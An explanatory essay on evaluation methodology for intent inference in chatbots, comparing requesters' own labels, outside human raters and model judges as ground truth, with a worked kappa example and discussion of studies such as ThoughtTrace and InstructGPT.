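# Who decides what a user meant: requesters, outside raters and model judges as ground truth for intent

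## What is scored when a model infers intent, and who supplies the answer

Intent inference is the task of working out what a person wants from the words of their request. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has to do this with every message, because few requests spell out everything the person has in mind. Sometimes the inference is explicit, as when a researcher instructs the model to state what a user wants. More often, the model just acts on one reading of the request, and the user learns which one from the reply.

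The request "make this shorter", typed under a pasted text, may mean "cut the length" (reading A) or "make it simpler" (reading B). Squeezing a 400-word notice into 120 dense words satisfies only A, while a rewrite in plain sentences can satisfy B even if it runs longer than the original. Such a request is underspecified, meaning that its words fit more than one thing the requester (the person who wrote it because they wanted something) could want. It is also an ordinary request. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, found that writing, practical guidance and information seeking make up nearly 80% of conversations. According to *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, a summary from the United Nations University, two-thirds of writing requests ask ChatGPT to modify, edit or translate the user's own text.

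To score a model on requests like this, somebody has to write an answer key that records what each requester wanted. A model that trims the text earns the point if the key has "A" for that request and loses it if the key has "B". The score therefore measures agreement with the key, and it reflects how well the model understands users only as far as the key is right. Search engine researchers have long faced this problem. In *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval*, Thomas, Craswell and colleagues (2026) call a system's agreement with an evaluation its apparent effectiveness, and its agreement with what people care about its actual effectiveness. An evaluation is valid to the degree that it comes close to what people care about. They add that researchers have worked hard at raising apparent effectiveness and have done relatively little about validity.

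An answer key can also be too coarse to show what a requester meant. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) sorts messages into asking, doing and expressing, and its examples of "doing" include a request to rewrite an email in a more formal style. *WildSEEK* (2026), an evaluation of models on information seeking, has a content creation category that includes rewriting, summarising and translating. Under either scheme, "make this shorter" gets the same label whether the requester meant A or B. These labels are adequate for counting the kinds of things people ask chatbots to do, but a model could score perfectly on them and still misread every such request.

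### Three things "what the user meant" can refer to

Even if the answer key is fine-grained enough, what it records is still ambiguous, because "what the user meant" can refer to at least three things.

The *intent at asking* is what the requester wanted at the moment of sending the request. The *conveyed reading* is what a competent reader would take the request to mean from its words and the visible context. The *later account* is what the requester says they meant after seeing a reply, or after time has passed. Often all three coincide and nobody needs the distinction. Here is an invented case in which they don't. (With only readings A and B available, three things cannot all differ, so the case needs a third reading.)

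A building manager pastes in a 400-word notice about a boiler replacement and types "make this shorter". Many of her tenants are still learning English, and she wants a notice they can follow (reading B, her intent at asking). But she hasn't mentioned the tenants in the conversation, so a careful stranger who read it would think she wanted fewer words (reading A, the conveyed reading). The model returns 120 dense words. When she reads them, she realises that the tenants only need the dates and a list of what to do beforehand. When somebody then asks what she meant, she sincerely answers that she wanted just the dates and the instructions (reading C, her later account), although she hadn't thought of this when she typed the request.

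The 120-word reply counts as correct if the answer key records the conveyed reading and as wrong if it records either of the other two, though the model is the same in each case.

Philosophers of language have studied how what a speaker means can differ from what her words convey. Paul Grice coined the term "implicature" for what a speaker conveys beyond what she literally says. *Speaker Meaning, What is Said, and What is Implicated* (Saul, 2002) examines cases where a speaker's attempt to do this goes wrong, mostly using letters of reference. In one letter, the writer wants to warn a philosophy department against hiring Fred, so she writes only that he is a good typist and trusts the readers to infer the warning. She doesn't know that Fred has applied for a job as a typist, so the readers have no reason to look for a hidden message. She still meant the warning, because what a speaker means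 depends on her own intentions and not on what the reader thinks.

In another letter, the mistake is the readers'. The writer lists a candidate's main virtues as a philosopher as punctuality, an attractive choice of fonts and an encyclopaedic knowledge of illegal drugs. The committee skims the letter, retains only "encyclopaedic knowledge", and hires him. The writer can fairly reply that the committee should have worked out what was meant. Saul argues that Grice's notion of implicature is useful because it picks out what the speaker has made available to the audience, which may be less than she meant or more than the audience noticed.

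Saul writes about assertions between people, so her account applies to chatbot requests only by analogy, but the analogy is helpful. The building manager is in the same position as the writer of Fred's letter. She knew the fact that would have made her meaning recoverable, but did not notice that she had left it out. Had she written earlier in the chat that half the tenants were learning English, the same three words would have conveyed B. A conveyed reading therefore always depends on how much of the context the reader can see. The letter about fonts and drugs shows that a particular reader can also miss the conveyed reading, which is what a competent reader *would* take from the words.

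Which of the three an answer key should record depends on its purpose. If the purpose is to find out whether the assistant helped the manager, the key should record what she intended when she asked. If it is to find out whether the model misread her request, what her words conveyed seems the fairer test, since trimming the notice was a reasonable response to what she had typed (unless one thinks the model should have asked her what she meant). It is less clear when to use her later account, because it mixes memory with her reaction to the reply.

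### Who writes the answer key

A key needs an author, and there are three candidates: the requester, another person, and another model. They have access to different things.

A requester's own statement or choice about what they meant is a *requester label*. Only the requester has direct access to the intent at asking, and only the requester can give a later account. The two can look identical on a form, but they differ in when the researcher asks. In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had 1,058 people chat with language models and privately note, during the conversation, their reasons for sending each message. This comes close to recording the intent at asking, but Jin, Li and colleagues acknowledge that people can write down only the reasoning they are conscious of, and that knowing they must write it down may sharpen it. Thomas and colleagues raise similar worries about searchers,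 who may be unable to say what they are looking for and are interrupted by the question. The requester is poorly placed to judge the conveyed reading, because she reads her own words already knowing what she wanted.

An *outside rater* is a person or model that labels a request someone else wrote. Human raters see the request and as much of its context as their instructions allow, which varies considerably. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), which uses intent descriptions to help train safety classifiers, annotators inferred the user's intent "from the prompt alone" and wrote it down in one sentence. *WildSEEK* lets its raters use earlier turns of the conversation but not the user's later turns. The same message could get different labels under these two sets of instructions without either label being a mistake. If the manager had mentioned her tenants two turns earlier, a rater with only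 the prompt would choose A, and a rater who also had the earlier turns would choose B.

The rule against reading ahead makes sense if the aim is to label what the request conveyed when it was made. A follow-up such as "no, I meant simpler" is an account the requester volunteers later, and a rater who used it would be labelling with information the model did not have. But it may also be the transcript's best clue to what the requester intended when asking, so a study of that intent has some reason to allow it. An outside rater cannot observe the intent under any instructions and has to infer it, as the model does, from text that often leaves it open. Jin and colleagues note that several plausible reasons fit the same conversation, and that the correct one often depends on constraints or stakes that only the user knows.

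Researchers who label emotions in text have run into the same difficulty. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared outsiders' labels with the writers' own and found a significant mismatch. The paper raises the question of whether a model trained on outsiders' labels learns the emotion a writer expressed or a third party's perception of it. It measured emotion, not intent, but suggests that the problem extends to other tasks that infer private states from text.

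A *model judge* is a language model that a researcher uses as an outside rater, or to grade another model's answers. It works only from text, and its access to the requester is no better than a human outsider's. The classifier in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* receives the user's last message and the messages before it, with a prompt that defines the categories, and returns a label. In *Asking Grok* (2026), a study of how people on social media use the chatbot Grok, the annotating model received the user's prompt, Grok's reply and, where available, an earlier post from the thread. Thomas and colleagues class language models as third-party judges, alongside crowd workers and graduate students, and argue that researchers should hold all of them to the same tests.

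A judge that rates the 120-word notice as a good answer to "make this shorter" has in effect chosen reading A, even if no one asked it to label the intent. Unlike a label, the score does not show which reading the judge chose, so a reader of the results cannot tell how much of a low grade is due to a bad rewrite and how much to a different reading of the request.

Inconsistent vocabulary makes this research harder to follow, especially the word "gold". For Thomas and colleagues, a gold assessor is a topic expert who actually had the need behind the search, and everyone else is silver or bronze. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan that shares its main title with the paper by Chatterji and colleagues, the "gold" labels came from one of the study's authors. That author read about 50 conversations per country without knowing the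 model's predictions, using English translations of the Urdu and Portuguese ones. Of the conversations that the model labelled "expressing", only 35% had the same label from the author. The paper attributes this to mixed conversations, in which people disclosed things about themselves while also asking for something. That is a sensible explanation for the disagreement, but neither set of labels came from the users themselves.

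### Agreement and accuracy

When a study takes its labels from outside raters, the usual evidence of their quality is *inter-rater agreement*, which is how often raters give the same label to the same request. This is easy to confuse with *accuracy against the requester*, which is how often a rater's label matches the requester label. A numerical example shows how much the two can differ.

Raw agreement flatters raters when one label is much more common than the others, since two people who nearly always answer A will nearly always agree. Cohen's kappa, the most familiar correction, removes the agreement one would expect by chance:

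kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here means the agreement that two raters would reach if each kept their overall proportions of labels but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is what chance would produce, and negative values are worse than chance. A much-used rule of thumb from 1977 calls values between 0.61 and 0.80 "substantial". (Its proposers offered no evidence for the cut-offs, and kappa also shifts with the number of categories and how common each one is, so the adjective deserves little weight.)

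Now the invented case. A hundred people each type "make this shorter". Sixty of them meant A and 40 meant B, and we have a dependable record of which. Two outside raters label all 100 requests independently, with this result:

| | Requester meant A | Requester meant B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both raters say A | 49 | 26 | 75 |
| Both raters say B | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Raters split | 6 | 4 | 10 |
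| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The raters agree on 90 requests out of 100, so observed agreement is 0.90. The 10 disagreements split evenly, so each rater says A on 80 requests and B on 20. By chance they would both say A on 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the requests and both say B on 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so chance agreement is 0.68. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.69, which many papers would report as a good result.

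If we compare the same labels with what the requesters meant, both raters are right on 49 + 10 = 59 of the requests where they agree, and each is right on 5 of the 10 where they split, so each rater matches the requesters on 64 of the 100 requests. Chance agreement between a rater and the requesters is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56, so kappa is (0.64 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or 0.08 / 0.44, about 0.18. A rater who always answered A without reading the requests would match on 60, only four fewer.

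Most of the errors fall on the people who wanted something simpler. Each rater correctly identifies the intent of 52 of the 60 requesters who meant A, but only 12 of the 40 who meant B. Discarding the requests on which the raters disagree does not fix the answer key, because the agreed label is wrong on 31 of the remaining 90. A model that correctly inferred the intent behind all 90 requests would score 59 against that key, while a model that reproduced the raters' judgments would score 90.

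How can two people work independently, agree this well and be wrong this often? The likeliest way is that both rely on the same cue. "Shorter" usually refers to length, each rater goes by that, and the requesters who used the word loosely lose out twice. Thomas and colleagues describe a parallel from search: a measure of relevance might correlate with users' clicks because both follow the presence of key terms in a page's title, while neither follows relevance. Instructions can have the same effect. If a guideline told both raters to choose length whenever they were in doubt, and they were always in doubt, they would agree on all 100 requests and match the requesters on 60. (Kappa would then be undefined, since chance agreement would be 1.)

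Low agreement between raters is a good reason to distrust their labels, but high agreement does not show that the labels are right. When two raters label a request differently, at least one of them is wrong, so the ten requests they split on account for at least ten errors. In this case, both raters also mislabelled 31 of the 90 requests they agreed on, which adds another 62 errors. Thomas and colleagues state the general rule that an unreliable evaluation cannot be valid, but a reliable one can be invalid.

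In *Asking Grok*, two research assistants labelled the intent of other people's prompts using nine categories and reached a kappa of 0.673, which the paper calls substantial. When the researchers checked the annotating model's intent labels against human annotation, its balanced accuracy, an average in which rare categories count as much as common ones, was 0.767. The two assistants largely agreed with each other, and the model roughly matched human annotation, but neither figure measures whether the people who wrote the prompts would have chosen those categories. *Paved with True Intents* reports a kappa of 0.55 between its human annotators for whether a prompt is safe or harmful, which is a step further from what the user wanted.

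Few studies have measured both how well outside raters agree with each other and how well they agree with the requesters on the same requests. *Reliability and Validity of Query Intent Assessments* (Verberne, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2013) reports both for web searches. On one of its seven dimensions, how far a search depended on time, kappa was 0.48 between outside raters and 0.14 between raters and searchers. Verberne and colleagues concluded that agreement between outsiders is a poor estimate of validity.

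Agreement between raters counts as evidence for one target, the conveyed reading, which is what a competent reader would take a request to mean. If two competent readers independently take "make this shorter" to mean A, their agreement is relevant even if the requester privately wanted B. A study explicitly measuring the conveyed reading can therefore defend its kappa of 0.69 as evidence, provided that its raters had the same context as the model and read carefully.

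## The case for asking the requester

The requester is the obvious person to consult when scoring a model on the intent at asking, for two reasons. First, the intent is a fact about the requester. Whether the building manager wanted a shorter notice or a simpler one depends on what she had in mind when she typed, whatever her three words usually mean. Second, she knows circumstances that the text omits, such as who her tenants are. Her own report is therefore the best evidence available, and a stranger's reading is a substitute for when nobody can reach her.

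Ma, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Authors Should Annotate*, hold the most uncompromising version of this view. They write that "only the author of the document understands the true intent", and that even the most skilled annotator can at best notice an ambiguity and make an educated guess. Outsiders lack what psychologists call "privileged access" to another person's internal states, and they don't know the situation in which the person wrote. On this account researchers use outside raters for logistical reasons alone, because by the time they have the text they can no longer recover the writer's point of view. As evidence, Ma and colleagues cite an earlier study of sarcasm in which annotators reached an F1 score of 0.616 against what the writers had intended. (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one number, and 1 is perfect.)

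Jin and colleagues, who had people note their reasons while chatting with a model, explain that people put no more effort into a message than they need to and shape it to be efficient and socially appropriate, so the model receives only part of what prompted it. Psychologists who study how well people infer each other's thoughts also rely on the person who had the thoughts to report them. According to *Exploring Actual and Presumed Links*, a researcher can check a guess about someone's personality against what their acquaintances report, but the standard for a guess about someone's thoughts has to come, "more or less by necessity", from the person who had them.

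Early evidence from web search suggests that people leave out what they know. In *Collection and Analysis of Ground Truth Data for Query Intent*, Sappelli, Verberne and colleagues (2012) had searchers label 605 of their own queries. The searchers marked 90 as highly dependent on time, but only two of those contained a word related to time. None of the queries for which they wanted images contained a word such as "image" or "picture". More than half of the queries with a very specific goal were only one or two words long. These counts show that searchers leave such things unstated, but they don't show that others couldn't infer them. For example, a search for "weather Ghent" contains no word about time, but anyone would guess that the searcher wants the current forecast.

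A requester has two advantages over an outside rater in judging what she meant. She knows the circumstances of her request, but she can share them, so this advantage shrinks as raters see more context. She also has access to the intention itself, and she cannot pass that access on. If a manager wrote a request with her tenants in mind, a rater who knew everything about the tenants would still have to infer that she was thinking of them, whereas she may remember it.

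Ma and colleagues add that an outside rater who answers "not sure" lacks the information to choose, whereas a requester who gives that answer about her own message is more likely to mean that no option fits, perhaps because she hadn't decided between shorter and simpler. If so, an answer key that forces a choice would record an intent she never had, and only she could have revealed that.

However, this conclusion only ranks the sources of evidence, and the best one available can still be poor. Ma and colleagues concede that the wording of a question, its timing and after-the-fact rationalisation can all change what people report about themselves.

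### How researchers collect requester labels

Much recent work on chatbot intent, including *Asking Grok*, doesn't ask requesters what they meant. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real users' sessions with coding agents, the paper's own authors provided the 100 "gold" labels for what a prompt was meant to do. A researcher who wants labels from requesters has to reach them at or near the time of the request, and the main design choice is how close to that time to ask them.

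Sappelli and colleagues had participants label their own Google queries up to two days after making them. They wrote a Firefox plugin that stored the queries on each participant's computer, and participants periodically opened a form listing those from the last 48 hours. After three practice queries, which were the same for everyone, they labelled their own by topic, by the kind of result they wanted and on scales such as how specific their goal was. They could skip any query, and could delete more from a summary before the plugin sent anything to the researchers. Labelling queries later doesn't interrupt the search, but a person labelling a two-day-old query has to rely on memory.

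Jin and colleagues collected their labels during the conversation. They recruited people through Prolific, a website that connects researchers with paid participants, and gave them a tutorial and a short quiz. Each person then thought of a daily task, such as planning or learning something, worked on it with a chatbot for up to ten minutes, and did the same with a second task. The chatbot ran on one of 20 language models, and participants didn't know which.

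A button under each message the participant had sent opened a box for "your reasons for sending this message". A button under each reply opened a box for reactions, with a prompt to say where and why the reply was satisfying or not. The model never received these notes. After each task, participants also described what they had done and what they had expected from the chatbot.

Two details of the instructions may have made the notes less reliable. Participants read in the tutorial that the researchers would "evaluate their quality", which may have encouraged them to give a better reason than the one they had. They could also write notes at any time, even after the ten minutes were up, so some of the reasons may have been written after the fact. Each note is timestamped, so anyone using the data can separate early notes from late ones.

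Ma and colleagues questioned users inside a live product, a free shopping-recommendation chatbot called echo. When a user sent a message, the system discarded spam and greetings, and a small language model checked whether the message was relevant to anything the company wanted to know, such as the user's mood or how soon they meant to buy something. If it was relevant to enough of these things, a model wrote four questions on the spot, which appeared in a pop-up over the chat. The user could answer each with one click or one word, but had to wait at least five seconds before answering, to discourage clicking through.

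In October and November 2025 the chatbot showed 54,977 of these surveys, and users completed 84.3% of them, giving 185,548 labels. That is far more than any study with recruited participants could easily collect, and the people answering had come to the chatbot with requests of their own. But on a multiple-choice question, they could choose only among readings that a model had already generated. If the pop-up had offered the building manager "fewer words" and "more formal", she could not have said that she wanted a notice her tenants could follow.

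Psychologists use video to avoid interrupting people. *The Interpersonal ELIZA Effect* describes a method, developed by William Ickes and colleagues, in which a camera records two people interacting. Each person then watches the recording alone, reports what they were thinking at marked points, and guesses what the other person reported at the same points. Independent raters score how close each guess is. Chatbot researchers could use a transcript instead of video, but the requester would have seen every reply before explaining any of her messages.

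### What the notes add to the messages

Participants in *ThoughtTrace* wrote 10,174 notes on conversations totalling 17,058 user and model messages. (Jin and colleagues' abstract on the website of ICML, a machine learning conference, gives 10,556 notes.) At least four in ten messages had no notes, and the share may be higher because a message could have several. The notes are also brief, and about three quarters are 4 to 20 tokens (words or parts of words) long.

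Jin and colleagues had GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, score how well each message conveyed the reason its sender had noted, from 1 (no meaningful overlap) to 5 (full coverage). The average was 3.22, where a 3 means that the message captures some of the reason but not its core. Messages conveyed users' reactions to the previous reply less well, averaging 2.00. This is unsurprising, because 72% of the reactions were plain approval, which people may not bother to type before asking their next question. The reactions also measure satisfaction rather than intent.

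They then tested whether models could infer the notes. Three frontier models of early 2026 (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6) read the conversation up to a given message and wrote one sentence stating the user's reason for sending it. A model from a different company rated how closely this sentence matched the user's own note, again from 1 to 5. Scores for reasons averaged 2.93 and differed little between the three models. Scores for reactions averaged 2.54, even though the models could usually also see the user's next message.

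In one failure that Jin and colleagues describe, GPT-5.4 clearly misread a learner's question. The learner had asked how to start a motorcycle and what the switches do, then typed "Is it a must for a riders licence". The learner's note gave legal and safety reasons, such as avoiding arrest. GPT-5.4 took "it" to mean the switches and inferred that the learner wanted to know whether getting a licence involves being tested on them. A reply based on that reading would have answered the wrong question.

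Another failure is harder to classify. A student who was getting help with time management wrote that people in the house kept interrupting to ask for favours. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred that the student wanted advice on handling interruptions. In a note, the student explained that a solution had felt close, and that they had remembered another big problem and mentioned it to make the plan more personal. The grading model gave the inference 1 out of 5, but the student may well have wanted advice on interruptions too. The note explains why the student sent the message, while the model's inference describes what the student wanted. The 2.93 therefore measures how well models infer people's reasons for sending a message. These reasons overlap with what the message meant, but a model can read a request correctly and still score badly.

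Jin and colleagues conclude that models have difficulty inferring such thoughts. But they report no human baseline showing how well people could guess the reasons from the same conversations, scored in the same way. Without one, the low score has at least two possible explanations. The models may have missed clues that a careful reader would have caught, or the clues may not have been in the text, in which case no reader could have done much better.

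If people had averaged 4.2 on the same conversations, most of the shortfall would be due to the models. If people had averaged 2.9, the more likely explanation would be that the conversations didn't contain the answer, although people and models might also be missing the same clues. It would also help to have some participants write the same reason twice, a few minutes apart, and to score one version against the other. If even those pairs averaged only 4, nobody should expect a model to reach 5.

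Psychology has human scores from a related task. In *Empathic Accuracy and Observed Demand Behavior in Couples*, each partner tried to infer thoughts that the other had recorded, and judges gave each guess 0, 1 or 2 points for similarity. The men earned an average of 20.33% of the points available for thoughts. This percentage doesn't convert to the five-point scale, and people's thoughts while talking to a partner may stray further from the conversation than a chatbot user's reasons do. But the result shows that people can score poorly even with someone they know well, so a low score alone doesn't mean a model is bad at reading users.

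Another experiment in *ThoughtTrace* comes closer to showing that the notes contain something new. The same three models predicted each user's next message, and another model rated each prediction's similarity to the real message from 0 to 100. The predictions averaged 21.6 when the models saw only the conversation and 30.6 when they also saw the user's notes. Jin and colleagues used only examples whose notes a model had rated as informative, so the gain from typical notes may be smaller. The experiment also doesn't show whether a person could have worked out the same things from the conversation alone.

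More practically, the private reactions reveal bad replies that users never complain about. One user asked for a three-day gym routine and got one, along with pages of unrequested advice on nutrition and recovery. The user then calmly asked for a five-day diet plan, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview inferred that the user was satisfied. But the user had privately noted, "I didn't ask for tips, next steps, nutrition." In the conversations Jin and colleagues used for training, the notes yielded 1,000 usable cases of dissatisfaction, while the users' follow-up messages yielded 450. A researcher who assumes that the model understood the request whenever the user doesn't complain would miss many such cases.

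### Are requester labels better labels?

Ma and colleagues claim that requesters know things others don't. They also report that labels from the writer are "higher quality" than labels from third parties, as well as faster and cheaper to collect. They have a stake in this finding. Their paper describes a collaboration with a commercial chatbot, but its three lead authors list echo LLM, the company behind the chatbot, as an affiliation, and the paper promotes a labelling service that the company offers to researchers. It is therefore worth looking closely at how they measured quality.

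The comparison was about sentiment. It used 1,962 multiple-choice questions, six for each of 327 users, and a model wrote the questions and their four options. Most of the published examples are about feelings, but some are closer to intent. For instance, a user who had asked how to make a blanket was asked about their motive and could choose relaxing, making a gift, personal use or curiosity.

Three groups of outsiders then read the conversations and answered the same questions. The first was three open-weight language models. The second was 196 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The third was 30 volunteers recruited through personal contacts, whom the paper calls experts. The volunteers answered a sample of 300 questions. Each group gave three answers to every question it labelled.

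| Outside raters | Matched the user's choice | Matched it when all three raters agreed | Kappa between raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 42–43% | 50.5% | 0.36 |
| Experts | 42–43% | 63.0% | 0.12 |
| Mechanical Turk workers | 33% | 37.4% | 0.07 |

Guessing at random would match the user 25% of the time, so none of the groups did well. The models agreed with each other far more than the experts did, but were no closer to the users overall. When all three experts agreed, they matched the user more often than any other group did, but they all agreed on only 46 questions.

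These figures count the user's click as the correct answer, so users score perfectly by definition. They measure how much outsiders disagree with users, not whose labels are better. Some of the disagreement may come from the questions. One user who was thinking of dyeing their hair with coffee had to say how they felt about the smell, and the options included "a bit annoyed" and "wanting to avoid it". A person could easily feel both, but an outsider who chose differently from the user would count as wrong. None of the published sample questions offers "not sure", despite the paper's argument that a requester's "not sure" is informative. The Mechanical Turk figure probably also reflects haste, because the workers took about nine minutes over 30 questions, which Ma and colleagues consider too fast to have read every conversation properly.

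Ma and colleagues recognise that matching the user means nothing if the user's own answers are noise, so they ran another test. They showed a language model five questions that a user had received, with answers, and had it predict how that user would answer another question. In one condition the five answers were the user's own, and in others they came from outside raters. They reasoned that better labels should lead to better predictions. With the user's own answers, three models predicted correctly 43.1%, 46.2% and 46.9% of the time, which was 1.5 to 4.7 percentage points better than with answers from the best group of outside raters.

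The test used a user's own clicks to predict another click by the same user. A person's answers can predict each other because they reflect how the person feels, but also because they reflect how the person fills in forms. If a user always clicked the mildest option to get back to the chat, five of those answers would predict the sixth very well without revealing anything about the user's feelings. An outside rater who judged the feelings correctly every time would predict the sixth answer less well. The result is evidence that the users' answers weren't random, but it can't establish that they were more accurate than the outsiders'. Testing that would require using the labels to predict something other than the same person's clicks, such as whether the user later accepted a reply based on one reading of their request and rejected a reply based on another.

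The paper's best-known figure comes from advertising and doesn't settle the question either. Product recommendations from a system trained on users' answers had a click-through rate of 7.52%, against 1.40% for ads from an established advertising company. But the recommendations were written to fit into the conversation and the ads were banners, so the labels are only one of several possible causes of the difference. Clicking on an ad also doesn't directly show what someone meant by their request.

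### Practical objections

Requester labels come from people who agree to give them, and so far these people have been unusual or in an unusual situation. The 11 participants in the search study were all academic colleagues of the researchers, and about 40% of their queries were about computers. The participants in *ThoughtTrace* were mostly aged 18 to 34 and university-educated, which Jin and colleagues say is typical of frequent AI users. A bigger concern may be that they were chatting because a study had told them to think of a task. Their conversations had a median length of eight messages, compared with two in WildChat, a large collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. Jin and colleagues present the extra length as a strength of the data, but participants could also have written more because they had ten minutes to fill.

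Echo's users brought their own requests, but the company paid them $0.08 per answer. Some sent the chatbot phrases they hoped would trigger more paid questions, and Ma and colleagues filtered out several thousand users for this and other reasons, such as being outside the United States. The 84.3% completion rate comes from paid pop-ups shown to users who had passed the filters, so it is a poor guide to how many unpaid users would answer. The $0.08 also leaves out the most expensive requirement, a chatbot that thousands of people already use.

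The requests are also a selected sample. Participants in the search study could withhold any query, participants in *ThoughtTrace* chose tasks knowing that researchers would read them, and Ma and colleagues removed conversations about religion, politics and other sensitive subjects. These precautions are sensible, but people may be least explicit about the things they would rather not explain to a researcher. If so, the requests that outsiders find hardest to interpret are the most likely to be missing.

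Researchers can also ask people to donate old transcripts, which the Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group, describes as a workaround for researchers who can't get data from AI companies. Donated transcripts contain requests that no study prompted. However, donors choose which transcripts to share, and they explain what they meant only afterward, possibly months later.

Asking for reasons also makes the privacy problem worse, because a reason can disclose more than the request did. The motorcycle learner asked the chatbot a routine question about licences but told the researchers about wanting to avoid arrest. Jin and colleagues removed names and contact details before releasing the data, and their documentation prohibits attempts to identify participants or use the notes for manipulation, though this relies on people complying. Ma and colleagues keep their users' conversations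 private, which is safer for the users but prevents outsiders from checking the labels against the text.

Finally, each question also interrupts the requester, which limits how much a researcher can ask. Ma and colleagues kept each question to one click or one word because longer ones invite careless answers. With one click, the building manager could choose between "shorter" and "simpler" if the pop-up offered both, but she couldn't explain that many of her tenants are still learning English, which an outsider would have needed to know.

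## The case for outside raters, human or model

An outside rater can label any message in a chatbot log right away, but a researcher with a log of a million messages usually can't ask the users what they meant. Most of them are anonymous, and any the researcher did trace would have to remember why they typed three words several months ago.

Defenders of outside raters can also make two arguments that don't rest on convenience. The first is that an answer key should record what a request conveyed, because that is all a system can respond to. The second is that labels need only be accurate enough for the decision that depends on them.

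### Requests whose authors nobody can reach

Collecting labels from people who had the need is slow, even when researchers hire them. At TREC, a long-running series of shared evaluations of search systems, contractors make up search topics and later judge the results, so they know exactly what each query meant. Thomas and colleagues cite a case in which this took six contractors two to four weeks, though such evaluations typically cover only a few tens of queries.

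Outside raters can also grade repeatedly. A requester's intent can be recorded once and reused, but each new version of a model writes new replies, and somebody has to decide whether they satisfy that intent. The building manager might explain what she meant by "make this shorter", but she won't come back every month to grade another batch of notices.

The best-known use of outside labelling for language models is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out to make OpenAI's GPT-3 act on its users' intentions. Most of their prompts came from customers trying out the company's models on its website. The researchers hired about 40 contractors, asked them to do their best to infer what each prompt's writer wanted, and told them to skip prompts where the task was very unclear.

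The contractors wrote good replies to some prompts. For others, they ranked between four and nine of the models' replies. A ranking of nine replies contains 36 pairwise comparisons, so one contractor's reading of one prompt produced a lot of training data. The researchers trained a second model to predict the contractors' preferences and used its predictions as the reward in training the first.

Contractors also judged the main test, preferring the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of GPT-3 85% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues warned that a user's intention could differ from what a contractor inferred from the prompt alone, and that contractors couldn't see where a prompt or reply would be used. They did not measure how often this happened, but they reported that agreement between contractors was about 73%. A second group of contractors, who had produced no training data, preferred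 InstructGPT at about the same rate as the first. This is good evidence that the model hadn't just learned the first group's tastes, although the second group was also judging replies to prompts it hadn't written.

Skipping very unclear prompts probably removed many of the requests that outsiders were most likely to misread. To save money, the researchers also had only one contractor label most comparisons, so they couldn't see where a second contractor would have read those prompts differently. Early in the project, contractors rated whether outputs were potentially harmful, but the researchers dropped this question because it took too much speculation about how people would use the outputs. They still had contractors infer what an unknown customer wanted, which can take just as much speculation.

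Labelling more requests doesn't correct a mistake that outside raters keep making. *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from web search. Some people search for a site because they want to go to it, and raters who don't recognise these searches won't reward a search engine for finding the site.

The invented raters from earlier have this problem. They each labelled 80 of 100 "make this shorter" requests as "cut the length", but only 60 of the requesters meant that. With 100 labels, the standard error of the 80% figure is 4 percentage points, and with 10,000 labels it is 0.4 points. The larger study would give a more precise estimate of the wrong figure. A random sample of only 200 requesters would have a standard error of about 3.5 points, but its estimates would centre on 60%, the correct figure.

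Scale matters more when a researcher is looking for a small difference. Suppose two versions of a model succeed on about 70% of requests and differ by one percentage point. For that difference to be twice its standard error, the researcher needs about 17,000 requests for each version if each is tested on a separate sample. Few researchers can ask requesters about that many requests. Outside raters' mistakes also matter less in this comparison if they affect both versions equally, though somebody has to check that they do.

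### Gold, silver and bronze

How far outsiders can replace requesters depends partly on what the outsiders know. *Relevance assessment* (Bailey, Craswell and colleagues, 2008) compared three classes of people judging search results. Gold judges were task experts who had come up with the search topic, silver judges were task experts who had not, and bronze judges were not task experts and had not come up with the topic.

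The three classes of judges agreed little about which documents were relevant. Replacing one class with another changed the scores and rankings of search systems slightly but consistently, and Bailey and colleagues concluded that bronze judges may not be able to substitute for the others. Their study measured relevance, which depends on the document's content as well as on what the searcher wanted.

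Applied to chatbots, the classes separate two things an outsider can lack, expertise and the need behind the request. A professional editor would be a silver rater for the building manager's request. He would know how to write a notice for people learning English, but he wouldn't know that she wanted one. Replacing crowd workers with experts therefore fixes only part of the problem.

Another remedy is to give outsiders more context. *Overview of the TREC 2008 Enterprise Track* (Balog, Thomas and colleagues, 2008) describes an evaluation using the website of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. The previous year's judgments had indicated that outside judges needed extra material to match the agency's own staff. This time, all the judges were outsiders, and the organisers gave them the public's emails to the agency, the agency's final replies and the links in those replies.

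One topic had the short query "selenium soil", and the email behind it asked how to contact the group that had studied adding selenium to soil to improve the health of sheep. A judge who saw only the short query could easily have approved a page about soil chemistry that was no use to the person asking. The search systems could also use the email, though most relied on the short query, and only the judges had the agency's reply.

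### Is the conveyed reading the fair target?

The building manager never mentioned her tenants. If the answer key records what she intended, the model loses a point for missing something she could have added in one sentence, which seems unfair. A defender of outside raters can use Saul's reading of Grice's implicature to argue that a system should be judged only on what the requester made available to it. On that view, an outsider is a better judge than she is of whether the model misread her, because the outsider sees only what the model saw.

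The argument works well when the goal is to find out what went wrong. Suppose a model's interpretation matches a careful outside rater's on 90 of 100 requests but matches what the requesters meant on only 64. An engineer who had only the second number might spend months improving how the model interprets text, when the larger problem is what people leave out of their requests. Having the model ask clarifying questions might help more.

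But a company may also want to know how often its product fails people like the manager. If the answer key counts her conversation as a success, the company will miss the failure, however excusable it was. Search researchers have long given judges information that the system lacked. Thomas and colleagues explain that judges work from descriptions of the task while the search engine gets only keywords, and that such advantages should help the evaluation reflect the searcher's experience more closely than the system does.

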